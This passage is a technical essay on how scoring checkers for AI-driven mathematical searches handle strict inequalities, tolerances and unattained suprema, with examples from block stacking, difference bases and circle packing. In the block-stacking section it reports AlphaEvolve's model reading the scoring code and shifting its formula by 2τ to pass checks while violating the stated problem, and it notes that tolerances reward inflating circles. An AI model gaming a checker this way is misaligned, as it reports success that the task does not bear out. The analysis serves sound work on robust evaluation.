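The difference is large enough to make comparisons misleading. With flat triangles allowed, the maximum for an n-by-n grid appears to be 2n − 2, though nobody has proved it. For n = 16 that would be 30 points, compared with the 28 that Georgiev and colleagues give with flat triangles forbidden. Under the same restriction, AlphaEvolve found 112 points on the 64-by-64 grid, two more than the previous record. If the 2n − 2 pattern holds, the maximum with flat triangles allowed would be 126. A checker that skipped flat triangles could therefore accept an ordinary solution to the problem that allows them as a large new record for the problem that forbids them.

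### Planes and straight corners

A plane is to a sphere roughly what a flat triangle is to a proper one. Georgiev and colleagues looked for the largest set of points in an n-by-n-by-n grid such that no five "lie on a sphere or a plane", and here too the statement names the degenerate case. One equation covers both surfaces:

a(x² + y² + z²) + bx + cy + dz + e = 0.

If a is not zero and the equation has at least two solutions, it describes a sphere. If a is zero, it describes a plane. Five points all satisfy some equation of this kind, with coefficients that are not all zero, exactly when the 5-by-5 determinant with rows (x² + y² + z², x, y, z, 1) is zero. A checker built on this determinant automatically counts planes as well as spheres. If a checker instead fits a sphere through four points and then tests the fifth, it divides by zero when the four points lie in a plane, so its author must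 decide how to handle that case.

If the rule covered only spheres and not planes, a whole row of the grid would satisfy it, since a sphere meets a straight line in at most two points. Because the rule also covers planes, each of the n horizontal layers can hold at most four points, so the total is at most 4n. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sizes by one for n = 7, 8, 9 and 10, reaching 28 points for n = 10, where the upper bound is 40. All coordinates are small whole numbers, so a checker can evaluate the determinant exactly.

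A strictly convex polygon has an angle of less than 180° at every corner, while a weakly convex polygon may also have angles of exactly 180°. The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), joined in that order, outline a triangle with an extra point halfway along one side, so they form a weakly convex quadrilateral but not a strictly convex one. If the corners are listed anticlockwise, a strict check accepts only left turns, and a weak check also accepts three consecutive corners on a line.

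Floating point blurs this distinction. *The Dangers of Floating Point Arithmetic*, in the guide to LEDA, another geometry library, gives an example with thousands of points on a diagonal segment. Their convex hull should have two corners, the ends of the segment. Rounding pushes points slightly off the segment, and any that land outside the hull of the others can become extra corners.

The published problem in Tao's example requires a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at equal distance from it, but doesn't specify whether straight angles are allowed. The penalty on short sides doesn't exclude them, since a 180° corner can lie between two long sides. A weakly convex solution would be hard to repair, because bending the straight corners outwards would disturb the equal distances. The ambiguity caused no problem in this case, because AlphaEvolve found only polygons in which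 every corner has three others at equal distance, which were already known, and none with four.

The search for points without a convex k-gon requires the points to be "in general position", which here means that no three lie on a line. Every convex polygon among such points is strictly convex, so the choice between strict and non-strict convexity doesn't matter. Without this condition, and with polygons required to be strictly convex, someone could submit any number of points on one line. They would contain no such polygon, so the number the problem asks for would not exist.

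### Beating the average

Equality can also ruin a problem about probability. Draw four numbers X₁, X₂, X₃ and X₄ independently from one distribution on the non-negative numbers. How likely can we make the event

X₁ + X₂ + X₃ < 2X₄

by choosing the distribution well? Bellec and Fritz (2024), in *On maximizing the probability of a linear inequality between iid random variables*, proved that the supremum lies between 0.400695 and 0.417. If "less than" becomes "at most", the distribution that always gives 0 turns the condition into 0 ≤ 0 and scores 1.

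A fair coin with faces 0 and 1 shows how much ties matter. Of the 16 equally likely outcomes, four satisfy the strict inequality. In these, X₄ is 1 and at most one of the others is 1. Another four are ties, which occur when all the values are 0 or when X₄ and exactly two others are 1. The coin's score is therefore 1/4 under "less than" and 1/2 under "at most", and 1/2 is above the proven limit for the strict problem.

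Ties can also add to the chance of winning in the strict problem if the distribution breaks them. Bellec and Fritz add to each number a second independent draw, scaled down so far that it matters only when the main draws tie, then a third on a still smaller scale, and so on. Each tie is then replayed with the next draws. For the coin, the chance w of winning satisfies w = 1/4 + w/4, so w = 1/3. In general, if the main draws give a win with probability s and a tie with probability t, the overall chance of winning is s / (1 − t).

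A better choice of main draw raises the value. Assigning 0, 5 and 9 the probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 gives 208/567, or about 0.367. The bound of 0.400695 comes from assigning 0 a probability of about 0.474 and spreading the rest evenly over a long list of values ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve reached 0.389 within a few hours without expert hints.

For the upper bound, Bellec and Fritz first draw m numbers and then pick four of them at random, which gives the same probability. That probability is at most the largest share of picks that can satisfy the inequality, over all choices of the m numbers. With m = 4, any of the four numbers can go on the right. The inequality always fails when that number is the smallest or second smallest, so the share is at most 1/2, and the numbers 0, 0, 1, 1 achieve it.

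For m = 20 there are 19,380 inequalities, and the same argument eliminates half of them. Bellec and Fritz gave the remaining 9,690 to an optimisation program. Such programs accept only non-strict constraints, so Bellec and Fritz replaced "less than 2X₄" by "at most 2X₄ − 0.00002", with all values between 0 and 1. The program found values that satisfy 8,076 inequalities, about 0.4167 of the original 19,380.

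The margin excludes solutions in which an inequality holds by less than 0.00002, so the true maximum for the strict problem might have been higher. A second program ruled this out without using a margin. It sorted inequalities into 1,614 separate groups, each of which adds up to a contradiction. At least one inequality in every group must therefore fail, so at most 9,690 − 1,614 = 8,076 can hold.

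A lenient tolerance would be much worse. If a checker tests X₁ + X₂ + X₃ < 2X₄ + 10⁻⁹, the all-zero distribution scores 1 again. A relative tolerance, which replaces the factor 2 with 2.000000001, prevents this because 0 < 0 is still false, but it counts ties between 1 + 1 + 0 and 2 × 1 as wins. A coin that shows 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise then wins whenever X₄ is 1 and the others are not all 1, which has probability p − p⁴. With p about 0.63, this is 0.472, well above the proven upper bound of 0.417. A smaller tolerance doesn't help, because any factor above 2, however close, gives the same 0.472.

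A simple solution for a distribution with finitely many values is to convert them to whole numbers. Shifting the values slightly to nearby fractions preserves every strict win, and multiplying them all by a common denominator makes them whole numbers without changing any comparison. Each winning outcome then wins by at least 1.

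## Bounds that are approached but never reached

A sequence of feasible constructions whose scores approach 1 proves that the supremum is at least 1, but not that any construction scores 1. The constructions may not converge, or they may converge to an object that violates a strict condition satisfied by every construction in the sequence.

Taking a limit also weakens "less than" to "at most", as in Agarwal's bound for 26 circles, unless the terms stay a fixed distance below the bound. For example, if every number in a sequence is at most 0.999, the limit is also at most 0.999, and so still less than 1.

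### Stacking blocks over the edge of a table

Georgiev and colleagues used a classic puzzle to test whether AlphaEvolve could get from special cases to a general formula. Identical blocks of width 1 form a single stack on a table, and the top block should reach as far past the table's edge as possible. Let xᵢ be the distance from the edge to the outer end of block i, counting from the bottom, with x₀ = 0 for the table itself. The problem asks for the supremum of xₙ over all numbers 0 = x₀ ≤ x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ such that

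(xᵢ₊₁ + … + xₙ) / (n − i) < xᵢ + ½ for every i from 0 to n − 1.

The centre of a block is ½ behind its outer end, so the left side minus ½ is the centre of mass of everything above block i. The condition is that this centre of mass lies strictly behind the outer end of block i, or behind the table's edge when i = 0.

With one block, the only condition is x₁ < ½. The block can extend 0.49 or 0.4999 past the edge, so the supremum is ½, but no permitted position attains it.

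With two blocks, the conditions are x₁ + x₂ < 1 at the table and x₂ < x₁ + ½ between the blocks. Adding them gives 2x₂ < 3/2, so x₂ < ¾. The positions x₁ = ¼ − ε and x₂ = ¾ − 2ε satisfy both conditions for any small positive ε, so the supremum of x₂ is ¾, which is again not attained.

For n blocks, let Aᵢ be the average of xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ. The conditions then read Aᵢ < xᵢ + ½. Including block i in the average of the n − i blocks above it gives

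Aᵢ₋₁ = ((n − i)Aᵢ + xᵢ) / (n − i + 1) > Aᵢ − 1 / (2(n − i + 1)).

Each step up the stack therefore raises the average by less than 1/(2(n − i + 1)). The first average, A₀, is below ½, and the last, Aₙ₋₁, is xₙ itself. Adding up the steps gives

xₙ < ½ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) = ½Hₙ,

where Hₙ is the n-th harmonic number.

The textbook stack has xᵢ = ½(Hₙ − Hₙ₋ᵢ) and meets every condition with equality. Multiplying all its positions by 1 − ε gives each condition a slack of ε/2, because the positions shrink but the ½ on the right-hand side doesn't. The scaled stack is strictly feasible and has an overhang of (1 − ε)½Hₙ, so the supremum is ½Hₙ for every n.

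Most accounts of the puzzle allow equality. *Overhang* (2007) describes ½Hₙ as the overhang the textbook stack achieves, and *Maximum overhang* (2007) calls it the maximum for stacks in which each block rests on at most one other. Georgiev and colleagues set conditions that leave the problem without a maximum, yet they caption their drawing of five blocks "arranged to achieve maximum overhang".

The restriction to one supporting block affects the overhang far more than the strictness does. Without that restriction, three blocks can reach an overhang of 1, compared with about 0.917 for the textbook stack, and four can reach about 1.168 instead of 1.042.

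### What the scoring code accepts

Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a function that takes n and returns a list of positions, and they scored the list with a short Python function. The table follows the scoring function from top to bottom, with τ standing for its constant FLOAT_TOLERANCE.

| Part of the code | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No blocks | n = 0 | returns 0 |
| One block | x₁ − ½ ≥ −τ | returns −1 if true, otherwise x₁ |
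| Two or more blocks, at the table | average of all xₖ − ½ is at least −τ | returns −1 if true |
| Two or more blocks, at each block i below the top | centre of mass of the blocks above lies from xᵢ − 1 − τ to xᵢ + τ | returns −1 if false |
| Last line | none | returns xₙ |

With one block and τ = 10⁻⁹, the code returns −1 for the textbook answer, x₁ = 0.5, because x₁ − ½ is 0, which is more than −τ. It also returns −1 for 0.4999999995, even though that position satisfies the published condition. The position 0.499999998 passes with a score of 0.499999998, slightly worse than the textbook answer.

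The table-edge test requires a safety margin of τ, but the test between blocks uses τ as a tolerance, so the centre of mass may lie exactly above the end of the supporting block or up to τ beyond it. The code also doesn't check that the positions increase from bottom to top, but this is harmless because the derivation of ½Hₙ doesn't use their order.

Repeating the derivation with the code's conditions shows how high a score can get. The first average must be below ½ − τ, and each later step can be as large as (½ + τ)/(n − i + 1). In exact arithmetic the supremum of the accepted scores is therefore

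½Hₙ + τ(Hₙ − 2).

| Blocks | True supremum | Supremum under the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 − τ |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.5τ |
| 3 | 0.9167 | 0.9167 − 0.17τ |
| 4 | 1.0417 | 1.0417 + 0.08τ |
| 100 | 2.5937 | 2.5937 + 3.19τ |

With up to three blocks, the margin at the table more than offsets the leniency higher up. With four or more, the code accepts some stacks that reach further than any stable one. The excess is tiny, but exploiting it is the correct strategy for a program that only maximises the score.

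### The formula that came out

The textbook formula puts the centre of mass exactly above the table's edge, so it scores −1 for every n, the same as a stack that topples immediately. This is awkward when searching for a general formula, because the correct closed form gets no credit and only an altered version of it can score higher.

AlphaEvolve found such a version within a few iterations. The language model reasoned from the scoring code. It set every condition between blocks to equality and then moved the whole stack back by 2τ to pass the test at the table. In the notation used here, the result is

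xᵢ = ½(Hₙ − Hₙ₋ᵢ) − 2τ.

This satisfies every constraint of the scoring function, as stated in the model's explanation, but it doesn't solve the problem as published. Moving the whole stack leaves the distances between blocks unchanged, so with two blocks x₂ − x₁ is still exactly ½, and the problem requires it to be less than ½. The same violation occurs at every level of a taller stack. Scaling the positions by 1 − ε would have given a formula that meets all the strict conditions.

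The factor 2 has no mathematical meaning either. Any factor above 1 passes, and factors closer to 1 score higher, so in exact arithmetic no factor is best. A person reading the formula can delete the term because the constant's name shows its purpose. If the search had returned only decimals such as 0.499999998 and 0.749999998, someone would have had to guess that they stood for ½ and ¾.

The code can reasonably be defended against the complaint that it fails the right answer. The problem asks for a stack that remains stable, and a block whose centre of mass lies exactly above the edge falls at the slightest push. On this reading, 0.5 is infeasible and the code correctly returns −1.

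That reply justifies rejecting 0.5, but not rejecting 0.4999999995, which is stable. For one block, the margin isn't needed to guard against rounding either, because a computer stores 0.5 exactly and can test x₁ < 0.5 directly. Stability also doesn't explain why the code allows equality between blocks, where the physics is the same as at the table.

Harmonic numbers are fractions, so a checker could avoid the difficulty by using exact fractions and "at most" throughout. The textbook formula would then pass with a score of exactly ½Hₙ. Scaled stacks come arbitrarily close to this score, so ½Hₙ is also the supremum of the strict problem, and the paper could report it as such.

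### Three kinds of claim

A result about a best value v can make three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it needs | Two blocks, strict conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The supremum is at least v | one feasible construction that scores v or more, or one above q for every q < v | true for v = ¾, by the stacks with small ε |
| The supremum equals v | the same, plus a proof that no feasible construction scores more than v | true for v = ¾, by adding the two conditions |
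| A construction attains v | a feasible construction that scores exactly v | false for v = ¾ |

When the goal is to minimise a quantity, "at least" becomes "at most" and the supremum becomes an infimum, the greatest lower bound. A checker's output can support the first claim if the construction that passes is feasible. AlphaEvolve's two-block stack is not feasible as given, but it becomes feasible when both positions are multiplied by 0.999999.

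### One example for infinitely many sizes

The next problem involves only whole numbers, so rounding plays no part. A difference basis for n is a set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for 6. Let Δ(n) be the size of the smallest difference basis for n. Georgiev and colleagues looked for upper bounds on C, the infimum of Δ(n)²/n over all n.

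Because C is an infimum, every difference basis gives an upper bound on it. The four numbers above give a bound of 16/6, or about 2.667, and a set of 128 numbers that covers 1 to 6166 gives a bound of 128²/6166, or about 2.6571. Neither example shows that C equals the bound it gives.

Banakh and Gavrylkiv (2017), in *Difference bases in cyclic groups*, credit Rédei and Rényi with proving that Δ(n)²/n converges to C. One finite example therefore bounds the ratio for all large n. *Cardinalities of g-difference sets* (2025) outlines a proof by contradiction for a generalisation in which every number must occur as a difference at least g times. If the ratio had two limiting values, it would be near the higher one infinitely often, but a low ratio at one size carries over to all sufficiently large sizes.

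Singer difference sets show how a ratio carries over from one difference basis to larger ones. For any prime power q, such a set has q + 1 elements, and its differences leave every nonzero remainder on division by m = q² + q + 1 exactly once. For q = 2, {0, 1, 3} is such a set, with m = 7. A difference basis B for n and a Singer set D can be combined into the set of all numbers d + mb, with d in D and b in B. Every positive integer up to mn is a difference of two numbers in this set, because a pair in D gives the right remainder and a pair in B supplies the missing multiple of m.

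The new set has q + 1 times as many elements as B and covers m times as many numbers. Its ratio is the old ratio multiplied by (q + 1)²/(q² + q + 1). This factor is about 1.29 for q = 2 and 1.03 for q = 31. It tends to 1 as q grows but never reaches it.

The record with 128 numbers uses q = 31 and {0, 1, 4, 6}. Here m is 993, so the construction covers 6 × 993 = 5958 numbers. Banakh and Gavrylkiv list a version of the Singer set with all 32 elements between 209 and 993. Its differences are at most 784, which extends the coverage by 208 numbers, to 6166.

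AlphaEvolve could not beat the bound of 2.6571 unaided. After Georgiev and colleagues gave it code for generating Singer sets, it lowered the bound to 2.6390, which also proves that the older example did not attain C. Bernshteyn and Tait (2019), in *Improved Lower Bound for Difference Bases*, attribute a bound of 2.6458 to Golay's 1972 paper, but the other two sources give 2.6571. The new bound of 2.6390 is lower than both.

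A set of k numbers has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so n is at most k(k − 1)/2 and k²/n is greater than 2 for every n. Because C is the infimum of these ratios, this proves only that C is at least 2. A better argument raises the lower bound to about 2.4344, and Bernshteyn and Tait proved that C is strictly larger than this bound.

Suppose the ratios of some sequence of difference bases approached 2.4344. Each basis can be turned into a probability distribution on a circle, and a subsequence of these distributions must converge to a limit, because the space of all such distributions is compact, the analogue of closed and bounded. The limit would have to satisfy an exact equation, which implies that a certain number is both above 0.4 and below 0.1. This is a contradiction, so the ratios must stay at least some fixed distance above 2.4344. Computations suggest that this distance is around 0.001.

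Whether any finite set attains C is a separate question. If one did, C would be a fraction, k²/n. Golay thought that C "will, undoubtedly, never be expressed in closed form", which would rule out such a set, but this is only an opinion.

### A limiting function that scores zero

Problem 6.6 in the AlphaEvolve paper is a continuous relative of difference bases. Take a non-negative function f, shift it by t, multiply it by the original and integrate:

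a(t) = ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx.

The score is the smallest a(t) for t from 0 to 1, divided by the square of the integral of f. The problem is to find the supremum of this score.

In *Three Convolution Inequalities on the Real Line with Connections to Additive Combinatorics*, Barnard and Steinerberger (2019) started from the function that equals 1/√(1 − 4x²) between −½ and ½ and zero elsewhere. Its integral is π/2. As t approaches 1, the overlap between the function and its shifted copy shrinks, but the function is unbounded near ±½, and the two effects balance. They proved that a(t) is at least π/4 for every t strictly between 0 and 1.

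At t = 1 the two copies meet in a single point, so a(1) = 0 and the score is zero. A checker that tried only t = 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99 would miss this. Barnard and Steinerberger stretched the function to run from −½ − ε to ½ + ε, so that the copies still overlap at t = 1. The stretched function scores at least 1/(π(1 + 2ε)), which tends to 1/π (about 0.318) as ε shrinks. The supremum is therefore at least 1/π, even though the limiting function scores zero. Removing part of the function's middle then raised the bound to 0.37.

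Chen and Gu (2026), in *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant*, raised the lower bound to about 0.410378. Their limiting object is not a function, because it has a point mass (a positive amount of mass at a single point) at 0. They replaced the point mass with a tall rectangle of width δ and extended the rest by δ on the right, so that the autocorrelation does not decrease at shifts near t = 1.

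For δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this gives an explicit function with a score of at least 0.41037797734. Letting δ shrink to zero proves that the supremum is at least 0.41037797743. Chen and Gu state the two results separately. They do not claim that any function attains the second value or that their design is the best possible. If the supremum is larger than the second value, some ordinary function exceeds that value, because scores come arbitrarily close to the supremum even if no function attains it.

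The best general upper bound they cite is about 0.410767, so the supremum is known to within 0.0004. Barnard and Steinerberger left open whether any function attains the supremum. Fish, King and Miller (2020), in *Extensions of Autocorrelation Inequalities with Applications to Additive Combinatorics*, proved an inequality that any such function must satisfy, which restricts the candidates but does not show that one exists.

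## One packing problem under several checkers

The best value for 26 circles in a unit square is the same whether or not the circles may touch, but a checker's tolerance does change the scores. Several groups have published records for this problem since 2025 using different checkers, and the latest records agree to six decimal places. To compare them, we need to know how much of a score could come from the checker's tolerance.

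AlphaEvolve started the series by raising the record sum from 2.634 to 2.63586276. OpenEvolve is an open-source reimplementation of its design. The company Sakana AI designed ShinkaEvolve to need fewer attempts, and Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, report that it passed AlphaEvolve's score within 150 candidate programs. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, added reinforcement learning to OpenEvolve, which adjusts the language model during the search according to the scores its programs receive. FICO, an American software company, set its record without a language model, by giving the constraints to Xpress, its general-purpose optimisation program.

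### What each checker allows

OpenEvolve's checker allows circles to stick out of the square or overlap each other by up to 10⁻⁶. If the square were a metre wide, that would be a thousandth of a millimetre. The table compares this checker with the others.

| Checker | Tolerance | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 10⁻⁶ | Wang and colleagues |
| ThetaEvolve, during the search | 10⁻⁶ | Wang and colleagues |
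| ShinkaEvolve | 10⁻⁷ | Wang and colleagues |
| One programmer's independent replication | 10⁻⁹ | the prompt given to its language model |
| AlphaEvolve | 0 | Wang and colleagues |
| Sander's system | 0 | Sander |

FICO doesn't need its own row, because it tested its packings with the script that Google DeepMind published for AlphaEvolve's results.

The tolerance for ShinkaEvolve is the least certain. Lange and colleagues ask for circles that do not overlap and lie fully inside the square, but they mention no tolerance in their description of the task. The figure of 10⁻⁷ comes second-hand from Wang and colleagues, and a tolerance is a single constant that can easily differ between versions of a program. Any conclusion about ShinkaEvolve should therefore also hold if the true tolerance is 10⁻⁶, as in OpenEvolve.

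### The most a tolerance can buy

A checker with tolerance e accepts a circle with radius r and centre (x, y) if r ≤ x + e, with matching conditions at the other three walls. It accepts two circles with radii r₁ and r₂ whose centres are a distance d apart if r₁ + r₂ ≤ d + e.

Subtracting e from every radius without moving the centres makes the packing feasible. At the wall, r − e ≤ x, so the circle is inside the square. For the pair, the new radii add up to r₁ + r₂ − 2e, which is at most d − e, so the circles don't overlap. With n circles, the sum of the radii falls by n·e, so a tolerant score can exceed the best feasible score by at most n·e. For 26 circles and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the bound is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

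The repair takes off more than it has to, because each pair loses 2e when it only needed to lose e. A more careful version gives the exact gain. Subtract only e/2 from every radius. The pairs are now feasible, and each circle sticks out of the square by at most e/2, so the packing fits exactly into a slightly larger square of side 1 + e. Dividing all lengths by 1 + e turns this into a feasible packing of the unit square. All these steps can be reversed, so if V is the best feasible sum, the best sum the tolerant checker will accept is

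(1 + e)V + n·e/2.

The gain is e(V + n/2). With 26 circles and V near 2.636, this comes to about 15.6e, or 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The bound n·e is about two thirds too high, but it's easier to remember and never too low.

Two circles confirm the formula. Their best feasible sum is 2 − √2, so the gain should be (2 − √2 + 1)e, or about 1.59e, compared with the bound of 2e. The direct derivation starts from the same inequalities as before, now loosened by the tolerance. If s is the sum of the radii, the centres are at most 1 + 2e − s apart in each direction, so

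s ≤ √2 (1 + 2e − s) + e,

and solving for s gives 2 − √2 + (3 − √2)e, which is the same result.

With a large tolerance of e = 0.01, two circles of radius 0.3008 centred at (0.2908, 0.2908) and (0.7092, 0.7092) pass, although their radii sum to 0.6016 and the best feasible sum is 0.5858. Taking 0.01 off each radius makes the packing feasible, with a sum of 0.5816, which is 0.0042 below the best.

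These formulas assume the code applies the tolerance to lengths, but packing programs often compare squared distances to avoid computing a square root. If the test is (r₁ + r₂)² ≤ d² + 10⁻⁶, the permitted overlap is 10⁻⁶ divided by r₁ + r₂ + d. For two circles of radius 0.1, that is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, two and a half times the overlap permitted when the same tolerance is applied to lengths.

### The records side by side

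The last column of the next table gives each published score after the simple repair, which subtracts the full tolerance from every radius. Some feasible packing is certain to reach this reduced sum if the tolerance is as stated.

| Result | Published score | Tolerance | Score minus 26e |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586276 | 0 | 2.63586276 |
| FICO Xpress | 2.63591551 | 0 | 2.63591551 |
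| ShinkaEvolve | 2.635983283 | 10⁻⁷ | 2.635980683 |
| ThetaEvolve, tolerant task | 2.6359857 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.6359597 |
| ThetaEvolve, formal task | 2.63598308 | 0 | 2.63598308 |

The same script checked FICO's and AlphaEvolve's packings, and FICO's gain of about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ is larger than even a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could have produced. ShinkaEvolve leads FICO by about 6.8 × 10⁻⁵. If its tolerance was 10⁻⁶ rather than 10⁻⁷, its guaranteed sum drops to 2.635957283, which is still above FICO's. There is also geometric evidence that the gains are real, because the newer records come from a different arrangement of circles. Wang and colleagues observe that AlphaEvolve's packing is symmetric, while theirs is not and looks much like ShinkaEvolve's.

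Wang and colleagues claim a new best-known bound for ThetaEvolve. Their summary table supports the claim, listing 2.63598308 for ThetaEvolve and 2.63598283 for ShinkaEvolve, but their appendix gives ShinkaEvolve's score as 2.635983283. The table's number seems to be missing a 3. With the appendix's number, ThetaEvolve is behind by 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ instead of ahead by 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Neither comparison shows much, because a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ can add about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to the score, eight times the difference. Wang and colleagues mention that ShinkaEvolve reports one value with the tolerance and one without, but they don't say which is 2.635983283. It is probably the one with the tolerance, since it is just above the value where the searches with little or no tolerance stop.

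Two values like these can come from repairing the tolerant packing or from running the search again with a strict checker, which may well end in a different packing. If the tolerant packing's worst violation is no more than 10⁻⁸, for example, taking 10⁻⁸ off every radius lowers the sum of the radii by 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ and leaves 2.635983023, slightly below ThetaEvolve's 2.63598308. The size of the drop helps to distinguish the two cases. A repair never has to lower the sum by more than 26 times the tolerance, so a larger drop means the strict score belongs to another packing or someone shrank the circles more than necessary.

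The latest results suggest that progress on this problem has stalled. The independent replication reached 2.635983, and its tolerance of 10⁻⁹ can add less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ to that result. Sander included 26 circles among the targets in September 2026 and matched the record or came within 10⁻⁶ of it, but did not beat it. Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, likewise reports that its own search agent matched the best known value for 26 circles without beating it. Since several different methods stopped at the same number, it may well be the optimum, but nobody has proved that, and Agarwal's upper bound of about 2.717 leaves room for a better packing.

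### A gap of 0.00000024

AlphaEvolve also packed 21 circles into a rectangle with perimeter 4, whose proportions the search may choose. Its sum of radii was 2.36583213, and FICO reports 2.36583237, which is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ higher.

The formula for the exact gain still applies, since enlarging both sides of the rectangle by e adds 4e to the perimeter, and dividing by 1 + e brings it back to 4. For 21 circles the gain is about 12.9e, so a tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would be enough to make AlphaEvolve's packing "better" without any new idea. FICO's improvement is believable because FICO used DeepMind's script, not because of the size of the gain.

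FICO's own solver would not have been a reliable check on the claimed gain. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues at FICO and research institutes in Berlin explain that nonlinear solvers typically allow constraint violations of about 10⁻⁶. Applied to lengths, this tolerance could add 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to the sum for 21 circles, more than 50 times the claimed gain.

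They therefore treat the solver's answer as a draft. During the solve they use a small tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and slightly inflate the radii in the constraints, which leaves the true circles some slack. Afterwards they switch to arithmetic with as many digits as needed, hold the centres fixed, and enlarge all radii by the same amount until some constraint becomes tight. That closes the narrowest gap but leaves small ones elsewhere, so they go through the circles from smallest to largest and enlarge each until one of its constraints becomes tight. At the end they leave a margin of 10⁻¹⁵ for rounding.

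This repair shrinks the circles much less than subtracting a fixed tolerance does, because it removes only the actual overlap. The resulting radii may still not be the best for the given centres, since a circle that grows early can take up room that would have been better given to others. With the centres fixed, every constraint is linear in the radii, so linear programming can find the best radii, as Sander's starting program already did.

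Rounding published scores can hide larger differences than any of these tolerances can. Erich Friedman's online collection, which supplied many of the older records, gives only three decimals, so Berthold and colleagues suspect that they have beaten more of its entries than they can claim. They round their own sums down, which is safe when the sum is to be maximised, because the packing reaches at least the printed number. AlphaEvolve's score for 26 circles ends in 75 on FICO's page and in 76 elsewhere, presumably because one was cut off and the other rounded.

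### One search, two tasks

Wang and colleagues handle the difference between checkers by giving the two versions of the problem different names. Their searches run on CirclePacking-T (T for tolerance), which uses OpenEvolve's tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The formal task, CirclePacking, has zero tolerance. They get a result for it by slightly shrinking the radii of a packing found for CirclePacking-T.

They also correctly point out that their best packings would still beat AlphaEvolve's if every radius were reduced by 10⁻⁶. The reduction would lower a score of 2.6359857 to 2.6359597, still about 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ above AlphaEvolve's. Their headline figure of 2.63598308 appears to be a formal score, because their best tolerant score is higher.

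Separating the tasks is good practice, but the paper also compares training methods by their tolerant scores, and the tolerance interferes with that comparison. The table gives results for the larger of the two language models, with three runs per method.

| Method | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| With reinforcement learning, 65 steps | 2.6359840 | 2.6359857 |
| Without, 65 steps | 2.6354195 | 2.6359831 |
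| Without, 100 steps | 2.6359541 | 2.6359834 |

The best scores differ by at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, while the tolerance can add up to 1.56 × 10⁻⁵. The lowest of them, 2.6359831, equals the formal score to seven decimals, so that run seems to have used almost none of the tolerance. The run that scored 2.6359857 may have found the same arrangement and inflated it a little more. If so, it gained about a sixth of the possible increase, because the same arrangement could score about 2.6359987 under this checker.

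The mean scores are better evidence for reinforcement learning than the best scores. The means differ by 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ after equal numbers of steps, and by 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ when the runs without training get 35 extra steps. Both differences are larger than the tolerance can explain, though with only three runs per method, one poor run can change a mean substantially. Scoring the repaired packings would have removed the doubt about the best scores with almost no extra work.

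### The case for a tolerance in the search

The programs that these systems evolve usually place circles by numerical optimisation rather than exact geometry. Lange and colleagues describe one that starts from a spiral of circles, with some placed at corners and edges, and then alternates random changes with SLSQP, a standard numerical method for optimising under constraints. OpenEvolve's language model also produced a program that uses SLSQP. Such methods stop when the remaining constraint violations are small enough. The good packings they find usually have dozens of contacts, some with tiny overlaps.

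A zero-tolerance checker rejects such a packing. ThetaEvolve gives an invalid solution a score of −0.1, so without a tolerance an overlap of 10⁻¹² would lower a score of 2.636 to −0.1. The search might then discard its most promising program and keep a mediocre one whose packing happens to leave gaps. Under reinforcement learning, the language model would also be trained on the misleading score. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the search can keep the program, and a person can repair the packing later. Tolerances also help when people exchange results. A packing printed to ten decimals has a rounding error of up to 5 × 10⁻¹¹ in every number, so it would probably fail a zero-tolerance check.

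This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the program optimizes against the true constraints and violates them slightly. A program that optimizes against the tolerant constraints ends up next to the new limit, at 1.000001 instead of 1, and can exceed it just as easily. A search can also do well without a tolerance. AlphaEvolve set its record without one, and Sander's system equalled or nearly equalled the current record under a zero-tolerance checker for less than 30 dollars. A program can learn to shrink each circle's radius by 10⁻¹² before submitting the packing, which lowers the score by 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

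### The case against

Scores from checkers with different tolerances are not comparable, and readers seldom see the tolerance next to the score. Prompts also often give the language model the current record as a target. If someone copied ThetaEvolve's 2.6359857, which was scored with a tolerance, into a prompt for a search with a strict checker, the target might be a value that no feasible packing has.

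When the search is near the optimum, a tolerance also rewards inflating the circles instead of improving their arrangement. At 2.6359831, a better arrangement is very hard to find and may not exist, but inflating the circles by a few ten-millionths is easy.

Having the checker repair the packing avoids most of these problems. The checker measures the worst violation v in the submitted packing, subtracts v from every radius, and scores the result. An overlap of 10⁻¹² lowers the score by 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ instead of reducing it to zero, so the search doesn't face a sudden drop in score, and every score belongs to a packing that is feasible up to rounding. Inflating the circles doesn't raise the score, because the checker removes the excess. Sander's checker is close to this design, with a shrinking step after its zero-tolerance tests. The method only works for objects that can shrink, so it can't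 be used for kissing configurations, where every sphere has the same fixed size.

Some problems need no tolerance. AlphaEvolve and FICO also competed on placing 16 points in the plane to minimize the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, call this problem essentially unconstrained, because any set of distinct points has such a ratio. A checker only has to compute it. The square of the ratio fell from AlphaEvolve's 12.889266112 to FICO's 12.889246743, a change of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ that no choice of tolerance could have produced. The solver internally required all distances to be at least 1, but the violations it left of that constraint don't matter if the checker computes the ratio from the points alone.

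### Is zero tolerance exact?

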